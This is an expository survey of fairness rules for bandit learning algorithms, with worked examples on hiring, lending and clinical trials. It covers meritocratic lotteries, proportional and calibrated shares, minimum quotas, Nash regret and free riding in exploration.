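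The effect of this constraint on regret depends on the form of the function that links applications to merit. If merit is a weighted sum of d characteristics, with separate weights for each of k groups, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(4/5) · k^(6/5) · d^(3/5). This bound is polynomial, which counts as manageable in this field, but it becomes informative only after about d³k⁶ rounds, which is a billion for ten groups and ten characteristics.

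If merit is a conjunction, the fairness rule makes the lender's loss exponential in the number of possible requirements. A conjunction is a list of requirements that an applicant must meet all of, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Without the fairness rule, such a list is easy to learn. A lender starts by assuming that all d possible requirements matter, and lends to anyone who meets them all. When nobody does, it picks an applicant at random, and if that person repays, it crosses off every requirement they failed to meet. Each such success removes at least one requirement, so the lender's total loss is at most of order k²d.

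This lender is unfair because it prefers an applicant it is sure will repay over one who would also repay but whom it has not learned to recognise as reliable. The lender loses nothing by doing this, but the second applicant misses out on a loan for reasons unrelated to merit.

A fair lender would have to be sure about both, and in the worst case that takes about 2^d rounds. Suppose applicants arrive in order of how many of the d attributes they have, starting with none, and each of them would default. No earlier applicant had all the attributes of the next one, so the true list of requirements might be exactly the next applicant's attributes. The lender therefore stays unsure through nearly every combination of attributes, and 30 attributes have about a billion combinations. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for complete certainty before any prediction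 excessively strong for this reason.

### Many applicants and several places

The 2016 model assumes that one person from each group applies in every round and that exactly one of them is chosen. Few employers or lenders face these conditions. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, by the same group with Seth Neel, drops both assumptions. Any number of people up to k may apply, from any mix of groups, and a single weighted sum of d characteristics determines everyone's merit. The algorithm does not need to know anyone's group.

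If there are m places, the algorithm sorts the chains from highest to lowest and accepts whole chains for as long as they fit. When it reaches a chain too large for the places left, it fills them by lottery from that chain. Suppose five people apply for three places, with the intervals [0.80, 0.92], [0.76, 0.84], [0.62, 0.70], [0.50, 0.66] and [0.45, 0.52]. The top two form one chain and both get in. The other three form a second chain, and each has a one-in-three chance of getting the remaining place. If there is no limit on places, as with a lender that can fund every good loan, the algorithm accepts everyone in any chain that reaches above zero expected reward and needs no lottery.

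Regret in this version grows no faster than about d · k · m · √T. For the harder problem with separate weights for each group, the improved analysis becomes informative after about d²k⁴ rounds, down from d³k⁶. With ten groups and ten characteristics, that is a million rounds instead of a billion.

That is a large improvement, but still far from the scale of real hiring. The company in the hiring study received about 200 applications per opening and had roughly 440 openings in the period. With k = 200 and only ten characteristics, the bound for a single shared set of weights becomes informative after about d²k² = 4 million openings. The algorithm might well do better than its bound in practice, but the theorem gives the company no reason to expect that.

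The paper also simulates what happens to applicants without the rule. In each round, ten people apply, the learner may accept any number of them, and merit depends on two characteristics. Over 10,000 rounds, a UCB learner rejected nearly 400 people while accepting someone worse. This is about 0.4% of the 100,000 applications, in a problem that is easy to learn. In a second simulation, with a majority and a minority population, UCB was significantly more likely to do this to members of the majority, for the same reason that Asian applicants lost interviews in the hiring study.

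Joseph and his co-authors considered allowing a small fraction of unfair rounds but rejected the idea because those rounds could all fall on a small population. The same objection applies to accepting a 0.4% error rate to avoid a long lottery.

Chains become a more serious problem as the options get closer together. If the options form a continuous range, there are always others almost exactly as good as the best one. If the range has corners, a fair learner can still succeed, but its regret depends on the gap in reward between the best corner and the second best. If the options are the points of a circle, there are no corners, so the chain links every option and any fair learner has to choose completely at random for ever. Real groups of applicants are finite, but a large pool of very similar people comes closer to this case than a shortlist of three does.

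### Every possible case, and manipulated results

The 2016 rule covers only the applications that actually arrive. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, consider a video platform that picks one of a fixed set of creators to show to each viewer. The creators are the arms and the viewer is the context. Their stronger rule requires that, with probability about 1 − 1/T, the platform has no unjustified preference between creators in any round for any viewer who could arrive.

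Never favouring a worse candidate over a better one adds surprisingly little regret. When merit is a weighted sum of the viewer's characteristics, this constraint raises the lowest achievable regret over T rounds from order log T to order (log T)², and Zhang and Wang proved that this order is exact. For 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9, so regret is roughly nine times what it would be without the constraint, ignoring constants.

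The extra factor of log T comes from viewers for whom two creators are nearly tied. After t rounds, a fair learner cannot tell apart creators whose merits differ by less than about √(log T / t), so it must give them equal chances. The share of viewers for whom the merits are that close is proportional to this gap, and so is the loss on each such viewer. The average loss in round t is therefore about (log T)/t, which adds up to about (log T)² over T rounds.

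This result is consistent with the k³ bound because it describes growth over time for a fixed number of arms and assumes, as Joseph and colleagues do not, that every arm is the best by a clear margin for some share of contexts. That assumption is plausible for video creators, who each have an audience, but much less so for 200 people applying for the same job, most of whom would not be the best choice for any of the employer's openings.

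Zhang and Wang also consider tampering with the results, for instance by a seller who buys fake ratings. They cap the attacker's total distortion over the whole run at C. Suppose two creators are equally good for some type of viewer. With a budget that grows only with powers of log T, an attacker can distort a few early results and make the learner favour one of them permanently. The number of unfair decisions then grows in proportion to time, but regret stays at the same order as before because the platform earns the same expected reward from either creator. A platform that monitored only its total reward could therefore miss the problem.

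Their robust algorithm for the weighted-sum case extends its initial exploration by an amount proportional to C and requires a wider gap before it favours anyone. Its regret is of order (log T)² + C, which is again the best possible. But it needs to know C in advance, and real platforms rarely know how much cheating to expect.

In tests with ten arms over 5,000 rounds, the fair algorithm's regret was on the same scale as that of ordinary learners, and it made far fewer unfair decisions. When an attacker with a budget of 200 manipulated five of the arms over 10,000 rounds, the ordinary fair algorithm did badly too, while the robust one did much better. All the rewards in these tests were artificial, including the profits in the most realistic test, which assigned 6,497 real wines to three brokers.

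The robust version would not protect applicants from interviewers who consistently mark down one kind of person. A steady bias of 0.05 per interview adds up to 50 over 1,000 interviews and 500 over 10,000. Because the total distortion grows in proportion to the number of interviews, the allowance for C does too, and the regret guarantee becomes worthless.

### Merit by whose measure?

Merit in this theory is whatever the decision-maker wants more of. If a lender's reward is profit, the more profitable applicant has more merit, even if the profit comes from late fees. Like exploration, the rule does not correct for biased interviewers. If they underrate people with foreign accents, a δ-fair employer would choose by lottery until it was confident that those people succeed less often, then stop interviewing them, without ever breaking the rule.

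Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that leading definitions of fairness legitimise inequalities by appeal to "merit" and consider only differences in treatment within the algorithm. Both objections apply to δ-fairness. It compares applicants within one round at one decision-maker, so it puts no limit on how many employers reject the same person. They also object that fairness definitions look at gaps between groups and ignore gaps within them, but this does not apply to δ-fairness because it protects individuals.

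Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the decision-maker's interests, so that bias means a departure from maximum profit. Joseph and colleagues come close to agreeing when they describe their constraint as "entirely aligned with the goal of the algorithm designer". Kasy's criticism is right about the policy a δ-fair learner eventually reaches, which maximises profit. It fits the learning period less well, because the constraint then makes the decision-maker give up reward, sometimes a great deal, to avoid treating people unequally on weak evidence.

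Joseph and his co-authors reply that the rule is only a minimum. They assume that an accurate link between people's characteristics and their true quality exists, and promise fairness while the decision-maker learns it. They do not promise to correct for past injustice or biased data. The reply is reasonable within these limits, but it leaves out the cases people worry about most, in which the measure of quality is itself in dispute.

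Another option is to change what counts as merit. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) compares candidates by their rank within their own group, because bias or injustice may make rewards incomparable between groups. If interviewers took the same number of points off everyone in a group, the ranks would not change, so the bias would not affect the comparison. Bias against particular people within a group would still affect it, and somebody would have to decide which groups count.

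The reward does not have to be profit. A clinic could use each patient's expected recovery as the reward, and δ-fairness would then stop it from favouring patients who would benefit less. How good the rule is depends on the reward, so it matters a lot who chooses the reward.

### Long lotteries and closed doors

The rule protects strong applicants less than it may seem to. During the lottery phase, the learner follows the rule while giving excellent and poor candidates the same chance. In the two-group example, this phase lasts about 1,930 interviews. Someone from group A who applies at the beginning has an even chance against a weaker rival, while an identical person who applies after the phase ends is certain to get the interview. The rule allows this difference because it compares people only within a round.

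The employer also cannot shorten the lottery by acting on a reasonable hunch, because the guarantee has to hold whatever the truth turns out to be. Reliable records could shorten it by giving the learner narrower starting intervals, but most organisations have such records only for the people they chose.

The best defence of the lottery is that a learner that does not draw lots has to favour someone on evidence that cannot yet support the preference, and some of the people it passes over will be better than those it picks. Whether this justifies thousands of random decisions depends on how much a wrong decision harms the person. The lottery is easier to defend for a kidney or a school place than for one job interview among many.

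Once an arm drops out of FairBandits' chain, the algorithm never tries it again. An unlucky run could therefore exclude a good arm permanently, as can happen under greedy choice. The theory allows this with probability up to δ. Someone whose merit improves after being dropped would also stay excluded, because the algorithm assumes that merit never changes. Exclusion is less final in the versions with context, which recompute the chain for each set of applicants, but a person who reapplies with the same weak application will usually get the same answer.

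How far behind an applicant was makes no difference either. An applicant with a merit of 0.70 and a rival with 0.71 have equal chances in the lottery until their intervals separate, after which the weaker applicant has no chance. The definition would still allow the learner to give the weaker applicant a smaller chance, but FairBandits does not, because every such chance would add to its regret.

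## Chances in proportion to merit, and guaranteed shares

Once an employer has finished learning, δ-fairness lets it always reject an applicant who is only slightly weaker than a rival. Other rules permanently reserve a chance or a share for the weaker applicant, so they reduce the decision-maker's reward even after learning ends.

In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017), Liu, Radanovic and colleagues objected to giving every place to a group that is only slightly better. They proposed calibrated fairness, under which a candidate's chance of being chosen equals the probability that this candidate would have given the best result if the employer had tried everyone.

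Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, use the example of a website that promotes music albums. An ordinary learner soon shows only the album with the most clicks, even if others are almost as good, which may drive the other artists out of business. Under fairness of exposure, each album's share of the front page is proportional to its merit, or to some increasing function of it.

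Minimum selection rates do not depend on merit. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) guarantees each option at least a fixed fraction of the rounds and lets the learner allocate the rest freely.

### Dividing the same jobs three ways

Suppose a client gives jobs one at a time to two freelancers. Ann succeeds at 80% of jobs and Ben at 40%, and the client has had enough time to learn this.

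If shares are proportional to success rates, Ann's share is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Under calibrated fairness, her share is the chance that she would do better than Ben on the same job. Only Ann would succeed 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), and only Ben 8% (0.2 × 0.4). They would do equally well the other 44% of the time, and Liu and colleagues break such ties at random, so Ann's share is 48% + 22% = 70%. With a guaranteed minimum of 25%, the client gives Ben 25% of the jobs and Ann the rest. Each job that goes to Ben instead of Ann lowers the expected number of successes by 0.4.

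| Rule | Ann | Ben | Successes lost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 25% minimum | 75% | 25% | 0.10 |
| Calibrated chances | 70% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Proportional shares | 67% | 33% | 0.13 |

The three fair divisions are this close only because of the numbers chosen. If Ann succeeded 8% of the time and Ben 4%, proportional shares would still be 67/33, but calibrated chances would be 52/48. Proportional shares depend on the ratio of the two success rates. With two candidates and success-or-failure results, the gap in calibrated chances equals the difference between the success rates.

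These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' description of calibrated fairness as a special case of their rule, and no other function of merit would make the two match. If a third freelancer, Cat, succeeds 60% of the time, the calibrated chances are 60/40 for Ann against Cat and 60/40 for Cat against Ben. A function of merit would then have to score Ann 1.5 times as high as Cat and Cat 1.5 times as high as Ben, which makes Ann's score 2.25 times Ben's. But the calibrated 70/30 split between Ann and Ben requires a ratio of 2.33. The two rules coincide in one model that Liu and colleagues use, where the learner sees only which of two options did better. In that model, each option has a quality score, and its chance of being best equals its share of the total score.

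Calibrated fairness can also break δ-fairness. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Under calibrated fairness, the first option is chosen 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the second option gave 3 instead of 2, its average reward would rise to 1.2, making it the better choice, but it would still be chosen only 40% of the time because it would still give the lower reward 60% of the time.

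Under fairness of exposure, whoever runs the system chooses the function that converts merit into shares, and the shares depend heavily on that choice. In their tests, Wang and colleagues used exp(c × merit), with c between 3 and 10. With c = 4, Ann gets 83% of the jobs, and with c = 10 she gets 98%, which is almost the same as always choosing her. The moral case for weighted lotteries rests on people's claims to a good, but merit here is the decision-maker's expected reward, and the client can make the weaker person's share as small as it likes and still satisfy fairness of exposure.

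### A different benchmark for regret

Under any of these rules, ordinary regret grows in proportion to time. A client that uses proportional shares loses 133 successes per 1,000 jobs, however much it knows. Researchers therefore compare the learner with the best decision-maker that also follows the rule, which makes the regret figures much lower.

Wang and colleagues keep two accounts. Reward regret is the reward that the exactly fair shares would have earned, minus what the learner earned. Fairness regret adds up how far the learner's chances were from the fair shares:

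fairness regret = Σ_t Σ_a | π\*(a) − π_t(a) |

where π\*(a) is option a's fair share and π_t(a) is its chance in round t. A client that gave Ann every one of 1,000 jobs would have a reward regret of −133, because it beats the fair benchmark, and a fairness regret of 667. Neither number means much without the other.

They built two algorithms. The one based on Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each option in each round and sets the options' chances in proportion to the draws, instead of picking the option with the highest draw. If the draws are 0.7 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, Ann gets the job with probability 0.7/1.2, or about 58%. The UCB version finds the success rates within the confidence intervals at which fair shares would earn the most, and uses those shares. With K options and T rounds, both regrets grow no faster than about √(KT), ignoring logarithms.

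The fairness guarantee holds only if merit stays above some minimum and does not rise too steeply with reward. If one option succeeds 0.2% of the time and another 0.1%, their proportional shares are 67% and 33%, but finding out which is which takes thousands of tries, and the shares may be wrong until then. Wang and colleagues proved that if either condition fails, then for every algorithm there are cases where fairness regret grows in proportion to time.

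In one test, the 14 categories of a biological dataset served as the options. After two million rounds, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling had given almost all their choices to one category, although another was only slightly worse. The fair versions came close to the target shares. A much simpler method, which set the shares from current averages and occasionally chose at random, did nearly as well, probably because fair shares already make the learner try every option. When the algorithms also used context, their fairness regret no longer levelled off. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a linear model that did not fit the data.

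Liu and colleagues measure only the shortfall from calibrated chances. Their algorithm also draws a success rate for each option, but then simulates one success or failure at that rate and picks the option with the better result, tossing a coin for ties. The simulated results stay random even when the client knows both rates exactly, so Ben still gets about 30% of the jobs.

Another requirement is that options with similar results get similar chances in every round, so the algorithm has to start with a long phase of even choices. Suppose the client wants to be 95% sure that two identical freelancers' chances never differ by more than ten percentage points. With no assumptions about how much the freelancers differ, the formula requires about 6,600 jobs each before the algorithm may favour either. The resulting fairness regret is of order (KT)^(2/3), which for two options and 10,000 jobs is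 about 740, compared with about 140 for the bound of Wang and colleagues. The guarantee, however, applies to each round rather than to the total.

### Guaranteed turns

Patil and colleagues require that after any number of jobs t, person i has had at least r_i × t of them, rounded down, where r_i is that person's guaranteed share. Before each job, the client checks whether anyone is behind on their guaranteed share. If so, the person furthest behind gets the job. Otherwise, any learning method may choose. The check does not use merit, so the guarantee holds with certainty from the first job, even if the learning method is greedy choice. A tolerance setting lets people fall a fixed number of jobs behind.

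The benchmark here is a client who knows both success rates and gives Ben exactly his 25%. Compared with this client, UCB with a guaranteed share loses at most about 1.7 successes in total once there have been around 1,500 jobs, however many follow. The quota gives Ben far more jobs than UCB needs to judge him, so having to learn the success rates adds almost no further loss. The benchmark client loses 1,000 successes over 10,000 jobs compared with always choosing Ann.

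Chen, Modi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, noticed that a guaranteed minimum share may not reduce the number of successes when people are good at different things. If there are two equally common kinds of job and each freelancer is better at one of them, a client that always picks the better person splits the work evenly, so a minimum below 50% changes nothing. If Ben is better at only one job in ten, a 25% minimum forces the client to give him another 15% that Ann would do better. If Ann's chance of success on those jobs is 0.4 higher than Ben's, the client loses an average of 0.06 successes per job, compared with 0.10 if she were better by that much at every job.

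Their algorithm sets the chances for all kinds of job together, so that each person's average chance stays above the minimum. It makes no assumption about how results arise, so people may tire, improve or even try to mislead it. Its regret is measured against the best fixed set of chances that meets the minimum, chosen with hindsight. This regret grows no faster than about √(TMK), where M is the number of kinds of job. The minimum applies to Ben's chances, so an unlucky run could leave him with fewer jobs than the minimum share, which cannot happen under the rule of Patil and colleagues. Zhang and Wang also object that minimum shares can hide unjustified treatment in rare cases. Ben might get his 25% from common jobs while the client passes him over for a rare kind that he does just as well as Ann.

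People do seem to care about such minimums. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an online Tetris game, in which a computer chose who would play and users trusted it significantly more when it respected a minimum rate. The benefit of a guaranteed share to an individual depends on what the arms are. If they are two colleges, as in the interview example, a 25% minimum reserves a quarter of the interviews for graduates of the weaker one but doesn't guarantee any particular graduate an interview.

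### Guaranteed results

Getting a turn is of little use to someone who is likely to fail at it. In *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit*, Wu and Li (2025) guarantee each person a minimum average reward instead of a minimum share of turns, and also try to prevent long waits between rewards. Their intended application is wireless networks, where the reward is a successful transmission and the user benefits from it, as a patient benefits from a successful treatment in a drug trial.

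In each round, their algorithm gives every user a score:

score = debt + α × time since last reward + β × UCB estimate

The debt grows by the promised amount every round and falls by 1 with each success. The algorithm then picks the users with the highest scores. After a number of rounds that Wu and Li calculate, every user's expected total is at least what the network promised. Regret compares the algorithm with a network that knew every success rate and kept the same promises by a small margin.

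This rule moves work towards Ben, the weaker freelancer. If the client promises Ann and Ben 0.2 successes each per job handed out, Ann needs a quarter of the jobs and Ben needs half. The client gives the spare quarter to Ann, so each gets half the jobs, and the client averages 0.2 fewer successes per job than if Ann did them all.

Making rewards arrive more regularly increases the regret in Wu and Li's bounds. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds give a regret of about 3,700 and typical waits of about 1,000 rounds if the algorithm ignores waiting time. If it gives waiting time a moderate weight, they give a regret of about 10,000 and waits of about 100 rounds. Wu and Li don't know whether a better algorithm could improve on this trade-off.

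### Similar people, similar chances

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a fair system should treat similar individuals similarly. This usually takes the form of a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast one quantity can change as another changes. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, apply it to decisions with two options, such as lending or refusing. If p(x) is the chance of a loan for an applicant with characteristics x, then for any two possible applicants

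| p(x) − p(x′) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

A small L means chances must change slowly from one applicant to the next. The lender can obey the condition exactly from the first round, because it can see x and does not need to know anyone's merit.

Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a loan to someone with score x earns the lender x − 0.5. Without the condition, an applicant with 0.49 is always refused and one with 0.51 always gets a loan. With L = 5, the lender's best policy is to refuse everyone below 0.4, accept everyone above 0.6 and raise the chance steadily in between, so these two applicants have chances of 45% and 55%. This costs the lender about 1.3% of its profit. With L = 1 it costs a third. Xue and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss is of order 1/L² once L is large enough. As L grows, the band of applicants who face a lottery narrows,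 and the lender gains or loses less on each of them.

Xue and colleagues split the lender's regret, measured against the best policy that satisfies the condition, into two parts. Learning which loans pay adds about √T to the regret over T applicants, the same as without the condition. Learning the best way to be fair adds about T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when there are d ≥ 4 characteristics. With 10,000 applicants and ten characteristics, and ignoring constants, the learning part is about 100 and the fairness part about 3,600. They also proved a matching lower bound for one common way of measuring distance, so in that case no algorithm can avoid the fairness part.

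The fairness part arises because the best policy depends on who applies. If many applicants fall just above the cut-off and few just below it, the lender does better by shifting the whole band down, so that more good applicants get loans. Even a lender that knew what every loan would earn would have to learn where to place the band, separately for each stretch of the boundary between good and bad loans, and that boundary is large when applicants have many characteristics.

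Their algorithm tosses a coin for a short initial phase, then recalculates the best permitted chances from its records each time the number of applicants doubles. As long as applicants' characteristics vary continuously, it needs no further deliberate exploration, because the lottery band keeps producing results for both options. The evidence from real data is limited to two prediction tasks, where loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on census records and from 54.0% to 57.5% on employment records. Both tests reduced each record to three numbers, too few for the fairness part to dominate.

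The condition does not require the lender to favour better applicants, and someone must still decide how to measure the distance between applicants. If a two-year gap in employment counts as a large difference, the lender may treat a parent returning to work very differently from an otherwise identical applicant. Liu and colleagues avoid this choice by basing similarity on how results are distributed, but their learner must first discover those distributions.

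### Equal, hopeless and unknown candidates

If Ann and Cat both succeeded 60% of the time, calibrated chances and proportional shares would both settle at 50/50. If Cat dropped to 59%, the split would move by less than a percentage point. With a 25% minimum share, the same drop would lead the client to give Ann three out of every four jobs permanently. The Lipschitz condition guarantees equal chances to people with identical applications, rather than to people of equal merit.

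The rules differ most when one candidate almost always fails. Suppose Ben succeeds only 1% of the time. His proportional share falls to about 1%, which loses the client 0.01 successes per job. His calibrated chance is still 10.5%, mostly because there are about one in five jobs at which both freelancers would fail, and he gets half of those ties. A 25% minimum loses 0.20 successes per job, which is hard to justify to the client's customers. The client could not guarantee him 0.2 successes per job, because he would not achieve that even with all the work.

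Proportional shares can also entitle a candidate to more than one place when there are several to fill. If three candidates have merits of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and there are two places, the strongest is due 1.6 places. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* avoids this by assuming that with K places nobody has more than 1/K of the total merit.

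A candidate without a record does best under a minimum share, which needs no estimate of merit and applies from the start. Calibrated fairness can only use the client's current estimate. In the two-group interview example, where the better group starts with a failure and the other with a success, the simulation step of Liu and colleagues would give the better group a 1/4 chance of the third interview, compared with 1/6 under ordinary Thompson sampling. But that step responds only to the estimated average, so it treats a newcomer like someone with 500 successes in 1,000 jobs and gives the newcomer no bonus for being unknown.

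The UCB method for proportional shares can count uncertainty against a newcomer. Suppose the client knows that Ann succeeds 80% of the time and thinks Ben's rate is somewhere between 10% and 50%. Proportional shares would earn 0.68 per job if Ben's rate were 50%, and 0.72 if it were 10%, because Ben would get less of the work. The algorithm therefore assumes 10% and gives Ben 11% of the jobs, although his true rate of 40% entitles him to 33%. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, this method earned more than the Thompson version, partly because it broke the fairness rule more often.

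## Who bears the cost of learning

The rules so far protect people who compete to be chosen. In a drug trial every patient gets a treatment, but early patients are more likely to get a worse one because the doctors don't yet know which drug is best. Later patients benefit from what the doctors learn. If the patients come from different groups, one group may also bear most of this risk for the benefit of the others.

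### What an average hides

Suppose one plan for a trial gives three patients expected results of 1, 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another gives each of them 0.6. The first plan has the higher average, 0.67, so a learner judged by average regret should prefer it, even though it sacrifices the third patient. The geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product, reverses the ranking, because it is 0 for the first plan and 0.6 for the second.

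Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed judging learners by the geometric mean. If T patients arrive one at a time, then

Nash regret = μ\* − [m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T]^(1/T)

where μ\* is the success rate of the best drug and m_t is the expected success rate of the drug that patient t gets. Average regret has the same form, with the ordinary average of the m_t in place of the geometric mean. (The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining also relies on a product.) The geometric mean is never above the average, so Nash regret is never below average regret.

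Ordinary UCB can do terribly when judged by the geometric mean. Suppose there are T patients, one drug always works, and the other has a success rate of (1/(2e))^T. UCB starts by trying each drug once, so one patient gets the second drug. This adds only about 1/T to average regret. But the T-th root of that patient's success rate is 1/(2e), or roughly 0.18, and the geometric mean cannot exceed that even if every other patient is cured.

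Random assignment avoids this. If the doctors draw lots among k drugs, each patient has a 1/k chance of getting the best one, so their expected result is at least μ\*/k. With two drugs that work 90% and 10% of the time, alternating them and tossing a coin for each patient both give an average of 0.5. But the geometric mean of the patients' expected results is 0.3 with alternation and 0.5 with the coin, so a lottery among the early patients gives lower Nash regret.

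The algorithm of Barman and colleagues assigns drugs at random for a while, then switches to a UCB-type rule with a smaller bonus for drugs that have done badly. The refined version has Nash regret of order at most √(k log T / T). No learner can guarantee better than order √(k/T) even for average regret, so in the long run protecting the early patients adds almost nothing to the regret.

In the basic version, though, the random phase lasts for 16√(kT log T / log k) patients, where k is the number of drugs and T is the number of patients in the trial. With two drugs, that is about 8,200 patients in a trial of 10,000, and more than the whole trial if it has only 1,000.

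Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, showed that the special rule in the second phase is unnecessary. Their algorithm repeatedly goes through the drugs in random order until one has clearly shown a benefit, then runs standard UCB. Its Nash regret is of nearly the same order, and individual results may be negative as long as no drug is harmful on average. If each result is a success or a failure and the best drug works 70% of the time, the random phase lasts for roughly 2,600 of 10,000 patients. A trial of 1,000 patients would still end before that phase did, so every patient would get a drug at random, as in an ordinary trial with equal arms.

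The geometric mean also depends on what counts as zero. If doctors measure survival, and two drugs have rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the geometric mean is almost identical to the average. If they instead measure the same patients' improvement over no treatment, and the weaker drug adds nothing, one patient who is certain to get that drug makes the geometric mean for the whole trial 0.

### From the average patient to the worst-off

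Nash regret is one member of a family. The p-mean of the expected results is

M_p = [(m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T]^(1/p)

and p-mean regret is μ\* − M_p. At p = 1 it is average regret, and as p approaches 0 it becomes Nash regret. As p falls towards minus infinity, M_p approaches the result of the worst-off patient. If three patients have expected results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, M_p is 0.70 at p = 1, 0.62 at p = 0 and 0.54 at p = −1, and in the limit it is 0.30. A learner choosing between this plan and 0.6 for everyone would therefore take the unequal plan under Nash regret and the equal one at p = −1.

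For p between 0 and 1, the algorithm from 2025 has regret of order √(k/T), ignoring logarithms. For negative p, its bound rises to order k^((q+1)/2)/√T, where q = −p measures how strict the standard is. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, worked out how much of that increase is unavoidable. They proved that no learner can guarantee a regret below order

σ √(k^max(1,q) / T)

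where σ measures how noisy the results are, and they built an algorithm that matches this up to logarithms. With ten drugs, and ignoring constants, the best bound becomes informative after about 10 patients at q = 1, the same as for average regret. At q = 3 it takes about 1,000 patients, compared with 10,000 for the older algorithm.

The proof uses k drugs, only one of which works. A patient given a random drug has 1/k the expected result of a patient given the working one, and at strictness q the formula weights that shortfall by k^q. The doctors need information to improve the next patient's chances, but they learn little while they are unlikely to be using the working drug.

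Testing all the drugs equally makes this worse than necessary, because every patient's chance of getting the working drug stays at 1/k until the doctors have nearly finished testing. The new algorithm, UCB-HARE, puts the drugs in a random order and tests the r-th drug about 1/r as often as the first. Once any drug has a proven benefit, about half the patients get the best-proven drug while the rest continue the tests. The doctors are more likely to have found the working drug as they move down the list, so each new patient's prospects improve during the search. The experiments on UCB-HARE used only artificial data, where its advantage over equal testing grew with q.

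No algorithm can do well at the end of the scale, where only the worst-off patient counts. The first patient decides the score there, and no algorithm can do better than guess for that patient.

The same pattern holds when d characteristics describe each option. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of order d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for every p from 0 to 1. The bound gets worse as p falls below 0.

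### A fair chance or a good drug

In the coin-toss example, each patient's expected result is 0.5, but in any actual trial about half the patients get the drug that works 10% of the time. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that Nash regret averages over hypothetical repetitions of the trial before taking the geometric mean. His stricter version takes the geometric mean of the success rates of the drugs that patients actually got in one run, then averages over runs. On that measure the coin toss scores about 0.3, no better than alternating the two drugs. Ghosh also gives a bound that holds with high probability for a single run, since a group of patients goes through a trial only once.

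The stricter regret can still be of order √(k/T), ignoring logarithms, but only if every drug has some chance of working. If one drug never worked, giving it to a single patient would make the product zero, and the learner would have to try it to find out that it is useless. The constants are also very large. Ghosh's algorithm rotates the drugs until one has 3,780 × ln T successes, which for 10,000 patients is almost 35,000.

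Which version to choose depends on whether an equal chance of getting the better drug is fair to a patient who ends up with the worse one. In both versions, whether the patient recovered is irrelevant.

### One group tests, another benefits

A patient's group can matter as much as when they arrive. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies a learner that serves several groups that have different options available. Group regret is the part of the total regret from rounds in which the learner serves a given group.

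In the simplest example, half the patients belong to group A, who can take drug 1 or drug 2, and half to group B, who can take drug 1 or drug 3. The average benefits are 0 for drug 1, 0.5 for drug 2 and 0.7 for drug 3, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, suppose the doctors already know the average benefits of drugs 2 and 3. Drug 1 is the worst choice for everyone, but the doctors have to test it to find out.

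Each test on someone from A loses 0.5 and each test on someone from B loses 0.7, so testing only on A loses the least. The number of tests needed depends on the gap between the drugs: in the long run, the doctors need about 8 ln T tests to be sure that drug 1 is worse than drug 2, and 4.1 ln T to be sure that it is worse than drug 3. Group A would need all 8 ln T tests on its own, so it gains nothing from sharing a clinic with B, while B learns that drug 1 is worse than drug 3 without bearing any of the loss.

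Baek and Farias proved that this holds beyond the example. Whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, including a version of UCB, leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. In their 3,000-round simulation of the example, group B's regret hardly grew after the first 200 rounds.

Free riding is easy because it takes very little information. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) models several decision-makers who can watch one another, such as diners who read each other's restaurant reviews. A diner learning alone has regret that grows with the logarithm of time, but a free rider's regret never exceeds a fixed amount. If the other diner uses UCB, the free rider does not need to see the reviews and can go wherever the other has gone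 most often.

Copying can fail if the other diner is erratic. Jung and colleagues describe one who occasionally eats for a very long stretch at a restaurant that looks bad. That diner's average regret still grows only logarithmically, because these stretches are rare, but the copier's regret grows in proportion to time. When people differ in what suits them, a free rider may also need to know both the other people's characteristics and their results. Rival firms usually guard that information, but a clinic that treats both groups has it in its records, so one group can free-ride without anyone planning it.

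### Dividing the tests

Baek and Farias treat the groups as if they were negotiating over whether to pool their records. A group's gain is the regret it would have had alone minus its regret in the shared clinic. Their fair policy maximises the product of the gains, so any plan that leaves one group with no gain gets the lowest possible score. In 1950 Nash proved that this is the only solution with four properties: no group can gain more without another gaining less, groups in identical positions get the same, the units of measurement don't matter, and removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the outcome.

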